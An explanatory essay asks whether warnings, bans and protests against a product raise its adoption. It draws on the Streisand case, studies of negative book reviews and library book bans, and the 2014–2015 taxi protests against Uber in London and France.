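# Do warnings and protests against a technology increase its adoption?

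## What the claim says and how a campaign could raise or lower adoption

An opposition campaign is an organised effort to turn people or authorities against a product or technology through warnings, protests, boycotts or calls for a ban. Campaigners are often told that they are advertising the thing they attack, because more people learn that it exists, some of them try it, and its maker gains customers. If that is right, the campaign has backfired and adoption is higher than it would have been without the campaign. Adoption here means people, firms or states starting to use or build the technology. The best-known support for the idea comes from a lawsuit over a photograph of a house.

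In 2002 Kenneth Adelman, a software entrepreneur, began photographing the California coast from a helicopter to record erosion. His website held about 12,000 pictures. One showed a clifftop estate in Malibu, and its caption named the owner, the singer and actress Barbra Streisand. On 20 May 2003 she sued him for $50 million. Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023) quotes Adelman's lawyers as telling the court that the picture had been downloaded six times in the three and a half months before the suit, twice by Streisand's own attorneys, out of 14,418 downloads across the site. After the news broke, the photograph drew some 420,000 views within a month, according to the word-history entry *Streisand effect* (2024). A judge dismissed the case that December, and Streisand had to pay $177,000 in legal fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer's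 Legal Fees*.

Comparing six with 420,000 is not quite fair, because the first number counts downloads and the second counts views. Adelman recalled in Tacoma Daily Index's *Techie protects coastline* that perhaps nine to 15 people had looked at the picture in some months before the suit. Taking 15 as the monthly figure, views rose about 28,000-fold, while the download figure would imply a rise nearer 245,000-fold. The increase was enormous either way, but people who allege a backfire often make the same mistake in cases where it matters more, measuring one thing before the campaign and another after it.

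The name came later, in January 2005, when Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote about a Florida beach resort that had sent a legal threat to urinal.net, a site that collects photographs of urinals. Masnick wondered, in *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?*, when lawyers would notice that trying to repress something online tends to show it to many more people, and added, "Let's call it the Streisand Effect." The term now covers any attempt at suppression that brings its target more attention than it would otherwise have had.

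Why do some attempts at suppression blow up like this while others work? Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, look for the answer in outrage. Powerful people who do something that onlookers would think unjust have, on their account, five tactics for keeping anger down:

- hide the act;
- run down the target;
- reinterpret what happened, by lying, minimising the harm, blaming somebody else or choosing a kinder description;
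- use courts, inquiries and other official channels to give an appearance of justice;
- intimidate or reward the people involved.

Each of the censor's tactics has a counter. The target can expose the act, show the worth of the person or work under attack, call the act censorship, appeal to the public instead of an official body, and refuse threats and bribes. A Streisand effect occurs when the censor loses this contest, and media coverage usually decides the outcome.

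Streisand was badly placed to win. Techdirt reports that her lawyers tried to file the suit under seal and failed, so she could not keep it secret even at the start. The demand for $50 million might have frightened Adelman if she had sued him in private, but it made people angrier because it was public. Jansen and Martin write that she did not try to devalue the photographer, which is too generous to her. In her press statement *Software Tycoon Uses Streisand's Name to Promote His Website* (2003), she dwelt on the $445 million for which Adelman had sold two companies. She also maintained that her representatives had at first asked only for the removal of her name. If so, she wanted to break the link between her name and a particular house, and the lawsuit publicized that link.

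Famous cases like this one are poor evidence of how often suppression backfires. Jansen and Martin think the stronger party usually gets its way, and point out that a collection of Streisand effects has no control group. Schools and workplaces forbid things every day and nobody hears of it. Their larger example is Echelon, an electronic spying system that the United States ran with four allies. Investigators uncovered parts of it from the 1970s on, and Nicky Hager published a book about it in 1996, yet most of the public knew nothing of such programmes until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. The most successful censorship leaves no case to study. Studying only the cases that drew notice is an error called selection bias, and it affects stories about protests just as badly. People are more likely to retell the story of a campaign that visibly boosted its target than of one that quietly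 drove away a tenth of its target's customers. Some of the anecdotes may even be advertising. Masnick recalled, in Webworm's *20 Years of The Streisand Effect*, a period when people seemed to send legal threats as a marketing strategy.

### Suppression and opposition

Unlike a censor, a protester wants people to notice a technology and dislike it. The London taxi drivers who blocked streets in 2014 over the ride-hailing app Uber, for example, were not trying to keep the app secret. The publicity that Streisand was trying to avoid is part of a protester's plan. Whether the plan works depends on what people do after they notice the technology.

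Censors and protesters also differ in power. Much of the anger in Jansen and Martin's cases comes from seeing a strong party put pressure on a weak one. A hospital sued a man who had spoken to a newspaper after his wife caught an infection there and died. A Scottish council forbade a nine-year-old to photograph her school lunches. Protesters usually have no power to remove anything, so they must persuade a government, a retailer or the public to act for them. They are often weaker than the company they oppose, which has an advertising budget, and the press's fondness for underdogs may help them.

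When a celebrity pays lawyers to hide a photograph, people also infer that it is worth seeing. A protester, by contrast, says openly what is wrong with a product, and some listeners will believe it. Looking at a photograph is also free and takes a second, while most technologies require money, effort or a change of habit, so hearing about a technology is much less likely to lead to using it.

Some of the evidence about censorship still carries over. Publicity informs people who had not heard of a product, whatever its source or motive. A campaign that wins a ban also gains some of a censor's power, so it risks provoking reactance, the urge to do something because one's freedom to do it seems threatened. The Streisand cases are therefore a fair guide to obscure products and to prohibitions, but a poor guide to protests against something most people already have on their phones.

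### Four outcomes

"The protest only made it more popular" could mean that the product got more attention, such as headlines, searches or visits to a web page. It could mean that more people tried the product for the first time, for example by downloading or buying it. It could mean that more people were still using it months later. Or it could mean that more founders, companies or governments decided to build the technology or invest in it. People who make the claim tend to offer evidence of more attention and draw conclusions about the other three outcomes.

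Attention sometimes increases sales. Jansen and Martin recount that when Fox News sued the comedian Al Franken in 2003 over the words "fair and balanced" in his book's subtitle, the publicity sent the book to the top of the bestseller lists. They also quote the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that people "eagerly sought and read" writings censored by Nero when it was dangerous to own them, and forgot them once they were easy to get.

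In a better-measured case, attention rose but lasting use fell. Kiwi Farms is an internet forum whose members organise harassment. In August 2022 a hoax report by one of them led armed police to a Canadian trans activist, who responded with a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, drop the forum. Cloudflare did so 12 days after the campaign began, and other firms followed. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the effects using the forum's complete record of some ten million public posts, along with traffic and search data. Searches for the forum rose about seven-fold, its traffic doubled for a few days, and newcomers joined. The forum went down for about a week in September and again in October, then came back. But its posts, active users and traffic all settled at roughly half their earlier level. About 87% of the casual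 users left, compared with half of the core members.

A measurement taken in the first week would have shown a large backfire. The later fall shows that a spike in visits can be a very poor predictor of use. The effect of publicity alone is unclear, because the outages made the forum hard to reach at the same time.

The decision to build is even further removed from attention, and far fewer people make it. A campaign might deter a million customers from buying a product while convincing a few investors that the technology behind it must be powerful, and counting customers would miss the effect on investors.

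### The accounting

Marketers have long forecast these quantities separately. The advertising agency BBDO has used a model since the late 1960s that forecasts awareness, trial, repeat purchase and usage of a new brand separately, according to *News*, the article that sets out the model. ASSESSOR, a 1978 method for forecasting sales of packaged goods before launch, starts with the share of people who would try a product if they all knew of it and could all find it. It multiplies that by the share who will know of it and the share who will find it where they shop, then accounts for repeat purchase. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn write in *ASSESSOR Pretest Market Forecasting* that awareness "only creates the potential for consumer trial". In their example, a product would take 24.3% of the market if everyone knew of it and could find it, but only 23.5% of the target population will actually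 try it, so the forecast falls to 5.7%.

A similar product of shares can describe a campaign's effect:

**adopters = population × awareness × willingness × access**

Awareness is the share of possible users who know the product exists. Willingness is the share of those aware of it who want to use it, and access is the share of those willing who can obtain it. Willingness can mean wanting to try the product once or wanting to keep using it. That choice determines whether "adopters" are people who try the product or people who keep using it, and it has to stay the same throughout a comparison.

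For a fixed population, a campaign backfires only if

**(awareness after ÷ before) × (willingness after ÷ before) × (access after ÷ before) > 1**

"Before" is a proxy for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. The proxy is reasonable when nothing else is changing. But if a technology's users were already doubling every year, comparing adoption before and after would make almost any campaign look like a backfire. The better comparison is between actual growth and the growth expected without the campaign.

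Two invented examples show how much a campaign's effect depends on the product's starting point. In both, the campaign cuts willingness from 10% to 6%. For simplicity, everyone who wants the product can get it both before and after the campaign.

| | Obscure product: before | Obscure product: after | Famous product: before | Famous product: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 5% | 20% | 90% | 92% |
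| Willingness | 10% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adopters per million people | 5,000 | 12,000 | 90,000 | 55,200 |
| Adopters, after ÷ before | | 2.4 | | 0.61 |

Adoption of the obscure product rises 2.4-fold because awareness quadruples while willingness falls by two fifths (4 × 0.6 = 2.4). To avoid a backfire, the campaigners would have had to push willingness below 2.5%. Since 90% of people already know the famous product, awareness of it could rise by a factor of at most 1.11 (100 ÷ 90), so any campaign that cuts willingness by more than a tenth reduces adoption. Awareness of a product that 5% of people know could in principle rise twenty-fold.

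The same fall in willingness can also have different causes in the two cases. If the campaign against the obscure product changed nobody's mind, 5,000 of the 50,000 people per million who already knew of it would still adopt it. The other 7,000 adopters would come from the 150,000 who had just heard of it, a rate of under 5%. Average willingness would drop to 6% because the newcomers were less keen than those who had found the product on their own. Less keen newcomers cannot explain the famous product's losses. Even if none of its 20,000 newcomers wanted it, the average would fall only to about 9.8%. The rest of the fall has to come from people who already knew the product and turned against it. Lower willingness in a survey after a protest is therefore weak evidence of persuasion when the product was obscure, and much stronger evidence when it was well known.

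Changes in access can reverse the result for either product. If the campaign against the obscure product also won restrictions that kept more than 58% of the people who wanted it from getting it, adoption would be lower than before the campaign, despite the publicity. If the restrictions stopped only half of them, adoption would still be 20% higher than before.

The formula describes one product at one moment and leaves out a campaign's later effects. A parliament may pass a law three years after a protest march. Customers who abandon one company may switch to a rival that sells the same technology, so the technology keeps those users. Someone may read a warning and decide to build the technology it describes. Any of these could outweigh the first year's gain or loss of users, in either direction.

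## Bad publicity for little-known products

In the invented example of the obscure product, a campaign more than doubled adoption because it raised awareness of the product more than it put people off. Books can be used to test whether real people behave this way, because most readers have heard of very few of the hundreds of thousands of titles published, and shops and libraries record sales and loans. In this section, adoption means buying or borrowing a book.

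A newspaper critic who attacks a first novel can win it some readers, because the attack reaches thousands of people who had never heard of the book. Most of them do nothing, but a few see the title in a shop a month later and recognise it without recalling what the critic thought. Others remember the complaint and disagree with it. Someone who likes long, gloomy novels may buy one because a critic called it long and gloomy, and some parents will want a book because a school board removed it. A famous novelist, like the famous product in the earlier example, has few new readers to gain this way.

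Alan Sorensen, an economist who studied the question with two colleagues, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that most companies worry either about convincing people that their product is good or about making people aware that it exists. For a company with the second problem, he said, even negative publicity is valuable.

### Bad reviews of novels

Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, matched weekly American sales of 244 hardcover novels to their New York Times reviews from 2001 to 2003. Book critics do not award stars, so the researchers classified the reviews themselves. A program picked out the sentences likely to contain an opinion, and the researchers scored these in shuffled order and out of context. A review counted as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable.

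Every novel in the sample had a full-length review. Comparing reviewed books with unreviewed ones would have been misleading, because editors may choose books that are going to sell well anyway. The study instead followed each novel for up to four weeks on either side of its review and modelled the change from one week to the next:

**ln(sales this week ÷ sales last week) = effect of a review + effects of the calendar week, the book's age and television book clubs + error**

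The ratio makes it possible to compare a bestseller with a novel that sells 50 copies a week. It also accounts for the usual decline in a novel's sales after its release, which could otherwise hide the benefit of a review.

Good reviews raised sales by 32% to 52%, depending on how many books the author had already published. Bad reviews raised sales by 45% for authors with at most one previous book and lowered them by 15% for authors with ten or more. Sales of *Fierce People*, a novel by a new author, more than quadrupled after a reviewer complained that its characters had niches in society instead of personalities.

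The percentages measure the change in sales in the week after the review, not over a book's lifetime. For a novel selling 368 copies a week, the median in the sample, a 45% rise means about 165 extra copies. The 15% fall is based on only 23 books, and neither it nor the 45% rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. (Calculated the same way as the 45% rise, the fall would be nearer 13.5%.) The contrast between new and established authors is more reliable. If bad reviews affected both groups equally, a gap this wide would appear less than one time in 20.

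For 33 of the novels, the researchers had sales figures by metropolitan area. Reviews more than doubled sales around New York, where the newspaper has an unusually large share of its readers, and raised them by about 55% elsewhere. This difference makes it more likely that the reviews caused the increase.

But even a negative review in the New York Times may suggest to readers that a book is worth something, because the paper chose to review it at length. Berger and colleagues reply that this recognition should then have helped established authors too, and it did not. This reply is weak, because established authors need the recognition much less than beginners do. The experiments by Berger and colleagues are better evidence on this point, since the reviews in them did not give the books this kind of recognition.

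### Remembering the name and forgetting the criticism

In one experiment, 252 people read a book review, supposedly for a study of writing style. Some read a favourable version and others an unfavourable one. The same text was presented as a review of either *The Appeal*, a forthcoming thriller by John Grisham, or *The Report*, a book the researchers had made up. Half the participants straight away rated how likely they were to buy the book. The other half did so after a long series of unrelated tasks.

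People who read the bad review of the Grisham book were less willing to buy it than people who read the good one, whether they answered at once or after a delay. People who read the bad review of the invented book were also less willing to buy it when they answered at once, but after the delay they were about as willing as those who had read the good one.

Berger and colleagues suggest that people would forget a criticism of an unknown book sooner because they pay less attention to the details when they have no prior interest in the subject, and because they have nothing in memory to attach the details to. Someone who has read five Grisham novels can store "the new one is oversimplified" with their memory of the others, but someone reading about *The Report* has to remember both the book and the complaint.

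Another experiment, with 137 people, tested whether awareness was responsible for the change. Participants marked on an unnumbered line how aware they were of several books, so that they could not repeat their first answer later. They then read a review of either the invented book or Grisham's, did other tasks and marked the line again. On a 700-point scale, awareness of the invented book rose by 48 points among those who had read its review and by 9 among those who had read the review of Grisham's. Reading a review did not change awareness of Grisham's book.

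Compared with no review, a bad review made people less likely to say they would buy the Grisham book and more likely to say they would buy the invented one, though the second result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The bad review did not make people like the invented book more. Greater awareness of the book statistically accounted for much of the increase in their willingness to buy it.

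Participants in these experiments stated their intentions but spent no money, and the delay was filled with other tasks instead of several weeks of ordinary life. They also encountered the criticism only once, while an opposition campaign may repeat the same accusation for months, giving people many more chances to associate it with the name. So the forgetting in these experiments is probably a better guide to the effect of a single hostile news story than to that of a long campaign.

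The effect also depends on whom the criticism reaches. Earlier research found that one-star reviews on Amazon reduce a book's sales, even though most books on the site are obscure. Berger and colleagues' explanation is that people who read those reviews have usually found the book's page already. The same reasoning applies to protests. Pickets outside a shop mostly reach people who know what it sells, while a national news report about the pickets reaches people who had never heard of the shop.

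Bad publicity can sometimes help even famous products by reminding people of them. Berger and colleagues found that Michael Jackson's albums sold better on Amazon in 2003 and 2004 when newspapers were covering his legal troubles. People already knew who Jackson was, but the news may have brought his music back to mind. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive.

### Bans on library books

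A book ban combines bad publicity with a loss of access. In the United States, local school districts and public libraries usually make the decision, and parents or pressure groups start about two thirds of the cases. The ban takes the book off the shelves in one district, but people across the country can hear about it.

*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of bans using library lending records from 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. It focuses on the 25 recent titles that appeared most often in the ban lists of the American Library Association and PEN America, a free-expression organisation. Many of these books, including *Gender Queer* and *This Book Is Gay*, deal with race, gender or sexuality.

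They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group. The unaffected group was 349 books on other subjects that libraries had been lending about as often. In this staggered design, each of the 25 affected titles counted as banned in every state from the month after its first ban anywhere. Because those dates differed between titles, a general rise in library visits in one month could not easily be mistaken for the effect of a ban. Lending of the two groups had moved in parallel during the four months before the first bans, which makes the comparison more believable.

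Average lending of the banned books rose by 14.9% after the bans, while lending of the comparison books rose by 0.8%. After adjusting for differences between states, titles and months, the researchers estimated the effect at 12% over the following six months. In states where no district or library had banned any of the books, the increase was 11.2%. Libraries own a limited number of copies, so demand may have risen more than lending did.

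The average conceals large differences between books. The table converts the study's estimates for each group into percentages.

| Group of banned books | Change in lending after the first ban |
|---|---|
| The 25 most-banned titles | +12% |
| Those by less experienced authors | about +25% |
| Those by more experienced authors | none |
| Those with high visibility on Twitter | about +25% |
| Those with low visibility on Twitter | none that the study could detect |
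| The 443 other banned titles | none that the study could detect |

Experience here means the number of books an author had already published, much as in the study of New York Times reviews. Two different kinds of bad publicity, harsh reviews and school book bans, therefore helped the same kind of author. The Twitter result is harder to interpret. The researchers found no rise in tweets about the books before the bans, so an online uproar probably did not cause the bans. But they measured each book's visibility on Twitter over the whole period, including the months after the bans, so some books may have been prominent there because more people were reading them.

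Borrowing records from Seattle's public library suggest that many of the readers were new to the subject. Children there borrowed the banned books about a fifth more often after bans elsewhere in the country, and the increase came from children who had not borrowed books about race or gender identity in the first half of 2021. Ratings of the banned books on the review site Goodreads also rose relative to the comparison books. This may be because some readers judged the books for themselves despite the complaints, or because some gave high ratings to protest the bans.

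Ananthakrishnan and colleagues checked their result against Amazon sales ranks, where a lower number means more sales. After the bans, the rank numbers of the 25 titles fell by 41% relative to those of the comparison books. Using a public online calculator, the researchers estimated that this meant a rise from 90 copies a month to 360, although they warn that they do not know how the calculator works. Their estimate looks high, because if sales were inversely proportional to rank, a 41% fall would multiply them by about 1.7, taking a book from 90 copies a month to roughly 150. Both estimates imply a large percentage increase but still a small number of readers.

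The lending records cover whole states, so they cannot show what happened in the places that removed the books. Children in those districts may well have read the books less while everybody else read them more. In terms of the adoption formula, the bans raised awareness nationally and cut access in a few places. A federal ban would cut access everywhere, and the researchers state that their results are not evidence about that case.

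The researchers also chose the 25 titles with hindsight, picking the books that districts and libraries went on to ban most often, but measured the effect from each book's first ban. A first ban that caused an uproar probably led to more bans as well as more readers. The 12% figure therefore applies to bans that escalated, and it would be a poor forecast for the next book that a school board removes. When the researchers added less frequently banned titles, the effect shrank to about 5% for the 41 titles with at least four bans and about 3% for the 71 with at least three.

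### Bans that nobody noticed

Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024), in *Book bans in political context*, studied the same wave of bans and found almost no effect on readers' interest in the books, either nationally or within states. They started from all 2,532 bans that PEN America recorded in the 2021–22 school year and looked for changes in sales and other signs of interest, such as online searches.

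Langrock and Spoon report in *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that the bans covered 1,643 titles, and that 59% of the banned books were either children's books with diverse characters or non-fiction about historical figures and social movements. Unlike *Gender Queer*, most of these books had few readers. Spoon told 9News that most of the titles had no sales information and no searches even before the bans. In CU Boulder's *Women of color disproportionately targeted by book bans, study finds*, she attributed the lack of a backlash to the books having so few readers that hardly anyone knows about the bans.

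The missing data weaken the finding somewhat. *Quantifying the origins and impacts of book bans in U.S. public schools* (Spoon, Langrock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of the project, had sales figures for only 13% of the bans, library checkouts for 48% and Google searches for 62%. The checkouts came from Seattle, whose residents differ a good deal from those of the districts that ban books. None of the three measures moved noticeably in either direction. But obscure books have the most room to gain readers, and a book too obscure to appear in the sales data could have gained a few dozen without anyone detecting it.

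The two studies disagree mostly because they chose different books. If the 25 most-banned books gained 12% and all the others gained nothing, the average gain across 1,643 titles would be less than 0.2%, which no study of this kind could detect. Consistent with this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found no clear effect among the 443 less-banned titles in their sample. We should therefore expect no change in a typical banned book's readership outside the district, but an increase for a book whose bans have become a national story, especially if its author was little known.

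Criticism seems to backfire by publicizing a product only if many people hear it and the product is unfamiliar to them. Books by experienced authors on the most-banned list drew wide attention but were already well known, and their lending did not change. Lending also did not change for the typical banned children's book, which was obscure but whose ban few people heard about.

Sales figures from the market-research firm NPD fit this account, because they concern books that had already made the news. NPD Group's *NPD BookScan data shows sales spikes for books that have been banned* (2022) reported large increases for titles such as *Maus* and *Antiracist Baby* after challenges to them received wide media coverage. One case in the same data does not fit. Sales of Dr. Seuss books jumped in March 2021 after the company that manages the author's work announced that it would stop publishing six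 of them (Price 2022). Nearly all American parents already knew of Dr. Seuss. Customers were reacting to what they saw as a cancellation, so a famous product can gain from an attack without any increase in awareness. However, an annual reading celebration is held in March around the author's birthday, which weakens the comparison with February's sales.

Most book bans get little national attention. National outlets were the first to report only five of the 142 local ban events that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues traced through the news. National newspapers mostly wrote about bans as a trend, with individual cases as examples. Bans have since become much more common. PEN America counted nearly 12,000 in public schools over the past year, the highest total since it began tracking them five years ago, according to the Free Speech Center's *PEN America* (2026). Boing Boing's *Why are school boards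 banning books on ancient Egypt and digestion?* (2026) picks out *Home Life in Ancient Egypt* and *A Tour of Your Digestive System* from the 3,743 titles in a recent PEN America count. With thousands of banned titles for the press to cover, a ban is unlikely to make any one of them famous.

A Florida school board banned Alan Gratz's children's novel *Ban This Book*, and the irony brought it national attention. Gratz said in CBS News' *Book called "Ban This Book" is now banned in Florida* that the notoriety might help his sales but that most banned books and their authors suffer.

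An opposition campaign that the public ignores can still harm a product if the campaigners have another way to restrict access to it. For example, a pressure group that quietly persuades a school board to remove a book cuts access to it in that district without creating publicity that could attract readers elsewhere. A group that can only protest neither advertises the product nor harms it if nobody notices the protest.

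## Taxi drivers' protests against Uber

On 11 June 2014, thousands of London's black-cab drivers brought central London to a standstill by driving slowly through it. They were protesting mainly against Uber, an app for booking private cars. Uber calculated fares from the time and distance of each trip, and the drivers argued that this made the app a taximeter, which only black cabs may legally use in London. Drivers in Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Milan protested on the same day. Before the London protest ended, Uber announced that sign-ups in the city were 850% higher than a week earlier, and the press began reporting that the drivers had given Uber publicity.

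Adoption in this section means people signing up for Uber or riding with it and, in the later years, drivers working through ride-hailing apps.

### The 850% figure

The 850% figure in The Independent's *Uber registrations 'increase 850%' as black cab drivers stage London protest* comes from a statement by Jo Bertram, who ran Uber in the UK and Ireland. She called the day of the protest the company's biggest for sign-ups since its London launch two years earlier and concluded that "London wants Uber in a big way."

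An 850% increase means 9.5 times as many sign-ups. The Next Web noted that day that Uber did not reveal how many people had signed up the previous Wednesday. Bertram later told The Times that the new users were "in the thousands" (Pank, 2014). If that meant between 2,000 and 10,000, then about 210 to 1,050 people had signed up the previous Wednesday, in a city of more than eight million.

Even without the baseline, the surge can be measured in days of normal growth. If the previous Wednesday was typical and sign-ups stayed at 9.5 times that day's level until midnight, the protest day gave Uber 8.5 extra days' worth of new users, or 2.3% of a year's growth. The true gain would be larger if sign-ups stayed high for several days, and smaller if many of the new users would have joined later that summer anyway.

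Others also changed what the figure meant when they repeated it. Bertram was counting sign-ups, but City A.M.'s *Uber app vs black taxis* described a rise in downloads, and The Times described an increase in business. A rise in sign-ups doesn't necessarily mean more business, because many people sign up for an app and never use it.

Rankings in Apple's app store are better evidence of a surge, because they did not come from Uber. According to Pank, the app rose from 26th place on the eve of the protest to third the day after, behind FIFA's World Cup app and Facebook Messenger. Quartz's *London’s cabbies just gave Uber its biggest boost yet*, citing the research firm App Annie, reported a climb of 47 places to second by the end of the strike. The starting points differ, but both accounts describe a large jump. However, rankings don't show how many people downloaded the app.

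A brand consultant told The Times that the media exposure was worth up to £100 million in advertising. Even if 10,000 people signed up that day, that would be £10,000 per person. Such estimates are usually based on what the same airtime and newspaper space would have cost, and they are a poor guide to how many customers a company gained.

### Why people signed up

The organisers had considered the risk of giving Uber publicity. Steve McNamara, the head of the Licensed Taxi Drivers Association, told Pank that only a limited number of Londoners used minicab apps and that the vast majority of them would already know about Uber. *European taxi strike against Uber backfires as usage spikes* (Scuiletti, 2014) quotes Andre Spicer, a business school professor, who thought that lots of people had just heard of the app for the first time, but neither he nor McNamara cited a survey.

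Discounts, a new Uber service and a shortage of cabs could have attracted customers that day, as well as the publicity. CNNMoney's *Anti-Uber protests backfire in Europe* reports that Uber had advertised discounts in London newspapers before the protest. On the day of the protest, it launched UberTAXI, which let black-cab drivers take bookings through the app. The protest also took about 4,000 cabs out of service by the official count, and up to 12,000 by other estimates. They were due to be away from 2pm until just before the evening rush, according to *Traffic disruption caused by taxi protest on Wednesday 11 June* (2014), a notice from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. People who could not find a cab had a good reason to try Uber, although its cars had to use the same blocked streets.

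These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage made people aware of Uber | Many new users had never heard of it, and sign-ups stay high while the coverage lasts | A survey of new users; sign-ups by day |
| Cabs were missing | Sign-ups cluster in central London that afternoon, and people ride at once | Sign-ups and first rides by hour and place |
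| Discounts attracted people | The rise starts with the adverts, and new users claim the discount | Use of discount codes; cities with and without the offer |
| UberTAXI attracted people | New users book black cabs through the app | First rides by type of service |
| People were angry with the drivers | Many new users already knew of Uber, and some never ride | A survey; accounts with no rides after three months |
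| Uber was growing anyway | Sign-ups rise about as much in weeks without a protest | Daily sign-ups over the previous months |

Uber probably held most of these data. The few that became public rule out only ordinary growth as an explanation, since even sign-ups that double every three months rise by less than 6% a week.

GeekWire, using figures from the tracking firm AppFigures, reported that Uber's ranking was already climbing just before the protests. A shortage of cabs during the protests cannot explain that early rise, but adverts or advance news coverage could. Uber also told CNNMoney that demand rose especially strongly in London, where it had offered the discounts and launched UberTAXI. Marketing could explain this, although London's protest may also have caused more disruption than the others.

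A strike in France on 25 June 2015 led to another surge. Primack (2015), in *Uber downloads in France hit all-time high after strike*, had predicted that the lack of taxis would make people download Uber for the first time. Uber was the second most downloaded iPhone app in the country that Thursday, its highest position until then, and reached first place on Friday before slipping slightly over the weekend. Uber had been in Paris for four years, and taxi drivers had been protesting against it for at least one year, so fewer people were probably hearing of it for the first time. The shortage of taxis is therefore a more plausible explanation than it was in London.

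The protests very probably increased sign-ups for a day or two. But the public data cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effects of the discounts and the missing cabs, so the London case is much weaker evidence that bad publicity attracts customers than the studies of books are.

### The rules that followed

Some of the drivers were not trying to put customers off Uber. Richard Cudlip, a London cabbie and blogger quoted in The Next Web's *Totally failing London* (2014), insisted that the protest "absolutely was not about Uber", and Uber may have been the least of the drivers' concerns. In Trafalgar Square the crowd chanted for the mayor, Boris Johnson, to go, and many were angry with TfL for seeming to take Uber's side. Uber sign-ups on the day don't measure whether the protest succeeded for drivers who wanted regulators to act.

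The French drivers had the clearest success. *French court rejects Uber's challenge to legal restrictions* (2015) recounts that France passed a law restricting Uber and similar services in 2014, after large and sometimes violent taxi protests. From January 2015 it was illegal to connect passengers with unlicensed drivers, which was what Uber's cheapest service, UberPOP, did. Uber challenged the law in court and kept UberPOP running. In June, DW reported that Uber had recently announced plans to expand into three more French cities.

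On 25 June, striking taxi drivers blocked roads and set fire to vehicles. President François Hollande condemned the violence but also called for UberPOP to be shut down (Smith, 2015). The interior minister wanted police to impound UberPOP drivers' cars, and police detained two Uber executives. Uber suspended the service on 3 July (DW, *Uber France pulls the brake amid violence*, 2015). The company said UberPOP had 500,000 passengers and 10,000 drivers (Business Insider, *Uber is suspending one of its services in France*). The constitutional court upheld the ban that September (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-484 QPC du 22 septembre 2015*, 2015).

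The same strike was therefore followed by record downloads and, eight days later, by the suspension of the service the drivers most wanted to stop. A ban on the service was already law, but the strike probably made the government enforce it sooner. Protest on this scale may not have been necessary. According to Reuters' *Uber announces suspension of UberPOP in France* (2015), a German court banned similar services in March 2015 and an Italian court did so in May.

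Primack accepted that French politicians had given in to the drivers, but thought the drivers had won only a short-term victory and would lose customers in the long term. Simon (2026), in *Les taxis et VTC*, an official French report, counts more than 71,000 drivers active on ride-hailing platforms in 2024, against nearly 63,000 taxis. Yet the 2014 law and another from 2016 still govern the trade. Ride-hailing drivers need a professional licence and must take bookings in advance, and only taxis may pick up passengers who hail them in the street.

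The London drivers' protest had fewer visible results. In 2014 TfL held that Uber was not breaking the rules, though it asked the High Court to decide whether the app was a taximeter. Three years later TfL refused to renew Uber's licence, and *‘We’re Getting Our Roads Back.’ London’s Black Cab Drivers Hail Uber Ban* (Lewis, 2017) reported that black-cab drivers celebrated. But according to ITPro's *Uber's London licence extended by just two months*, TfL's reasons included passenger-safety concerns about Uber's failure to report serious crimes and the way it obtained medical certificates and criminal-record checks. The drivers may have kept up the pressure on TfL, but nothing in its stated reasons connects the decision with their go-slow.

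Uber kept operating while it appealed, and a magistrate granted it a licence in June 2018. TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) says the refusal made the company improve its culture and governance. TfL refused Uber a new licence again in November 2019, citing a pattern of failures (*Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, 2019). A judge overruled TfL in September 2020 and granted an 18-month licence, after which TfL itself granted one for two and a half years, according to Londontopia's *Uber granted two and a half year license to operate in London*. The current licence runs until March 2027. TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024) reports over 100,000 Uber drivers across the UK, up 70% since 2021, although the pandemic had probably lowered the 2021 figure.

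In August 2018, after several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves and others had campaigned for a cap on ride-hailing cars, New York's city council paused most new licences for these cars for a year. Cars that already had licences stayed on the road, so people could still use the apps. In Italy, the 2015 court ban did not end the conflict. Taxi drivers in Rome, Naples and Milan were on strike again in July 2022, according to *Uber Files sparks street protests*, a report by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

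Uber might have grown faster without these rules, so its growth does not prove that they had no effect. In its 2015 statement, Uber complained that 12,000 people in France had applied for licences and only 215 had received one since the new law came into force. The company had an interest in making the process look absurd, but a shortage of drivers even close to that scale would have meant fewer cars and longer waits. Whether adoption rose also depends on what we count as the technology. The French rules ended UberPOP, but booking a licensed driver through an app became more common than ever.

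### Why famous backfires mislead

Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, told CNNMoney that taxi companies often fight back "when we really succeed in a city". If he was right, growth causes protests, and cities with protests would tend to have faster-growing ride-hailing services even if the protests had no effect on adoption. This reverse causation hardly affects a comparison between one Wednesday and the next, but it can invalidate a comparison over a year, in which a company that doubles every three months grows 16-fold. Investors' valuation of Uber had risen fivefold in the year before the London go-slow.

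The protest figures are subject to selection bias because Uber chose which ones to publish. More than 30,000 drivers protested across Europe on 11 June, but the percentage that people remember comes from one city. If sign-ups in Milan had fallen that day, Uber would have had no reason to announce it. The book-ban studies had a similar problem, since the 25 most-banned titles gained readers while hundreds of others showed no detectable change.

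Journalists also tend to report a surge while it is happening, before they can know whether it will last. Uber's figure covers only part of one day, and we have no comparable figure for how many of those people were still riding in September. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms looked more popular than ever in the days after Cloudflare dropped it, but then lost about half its users.

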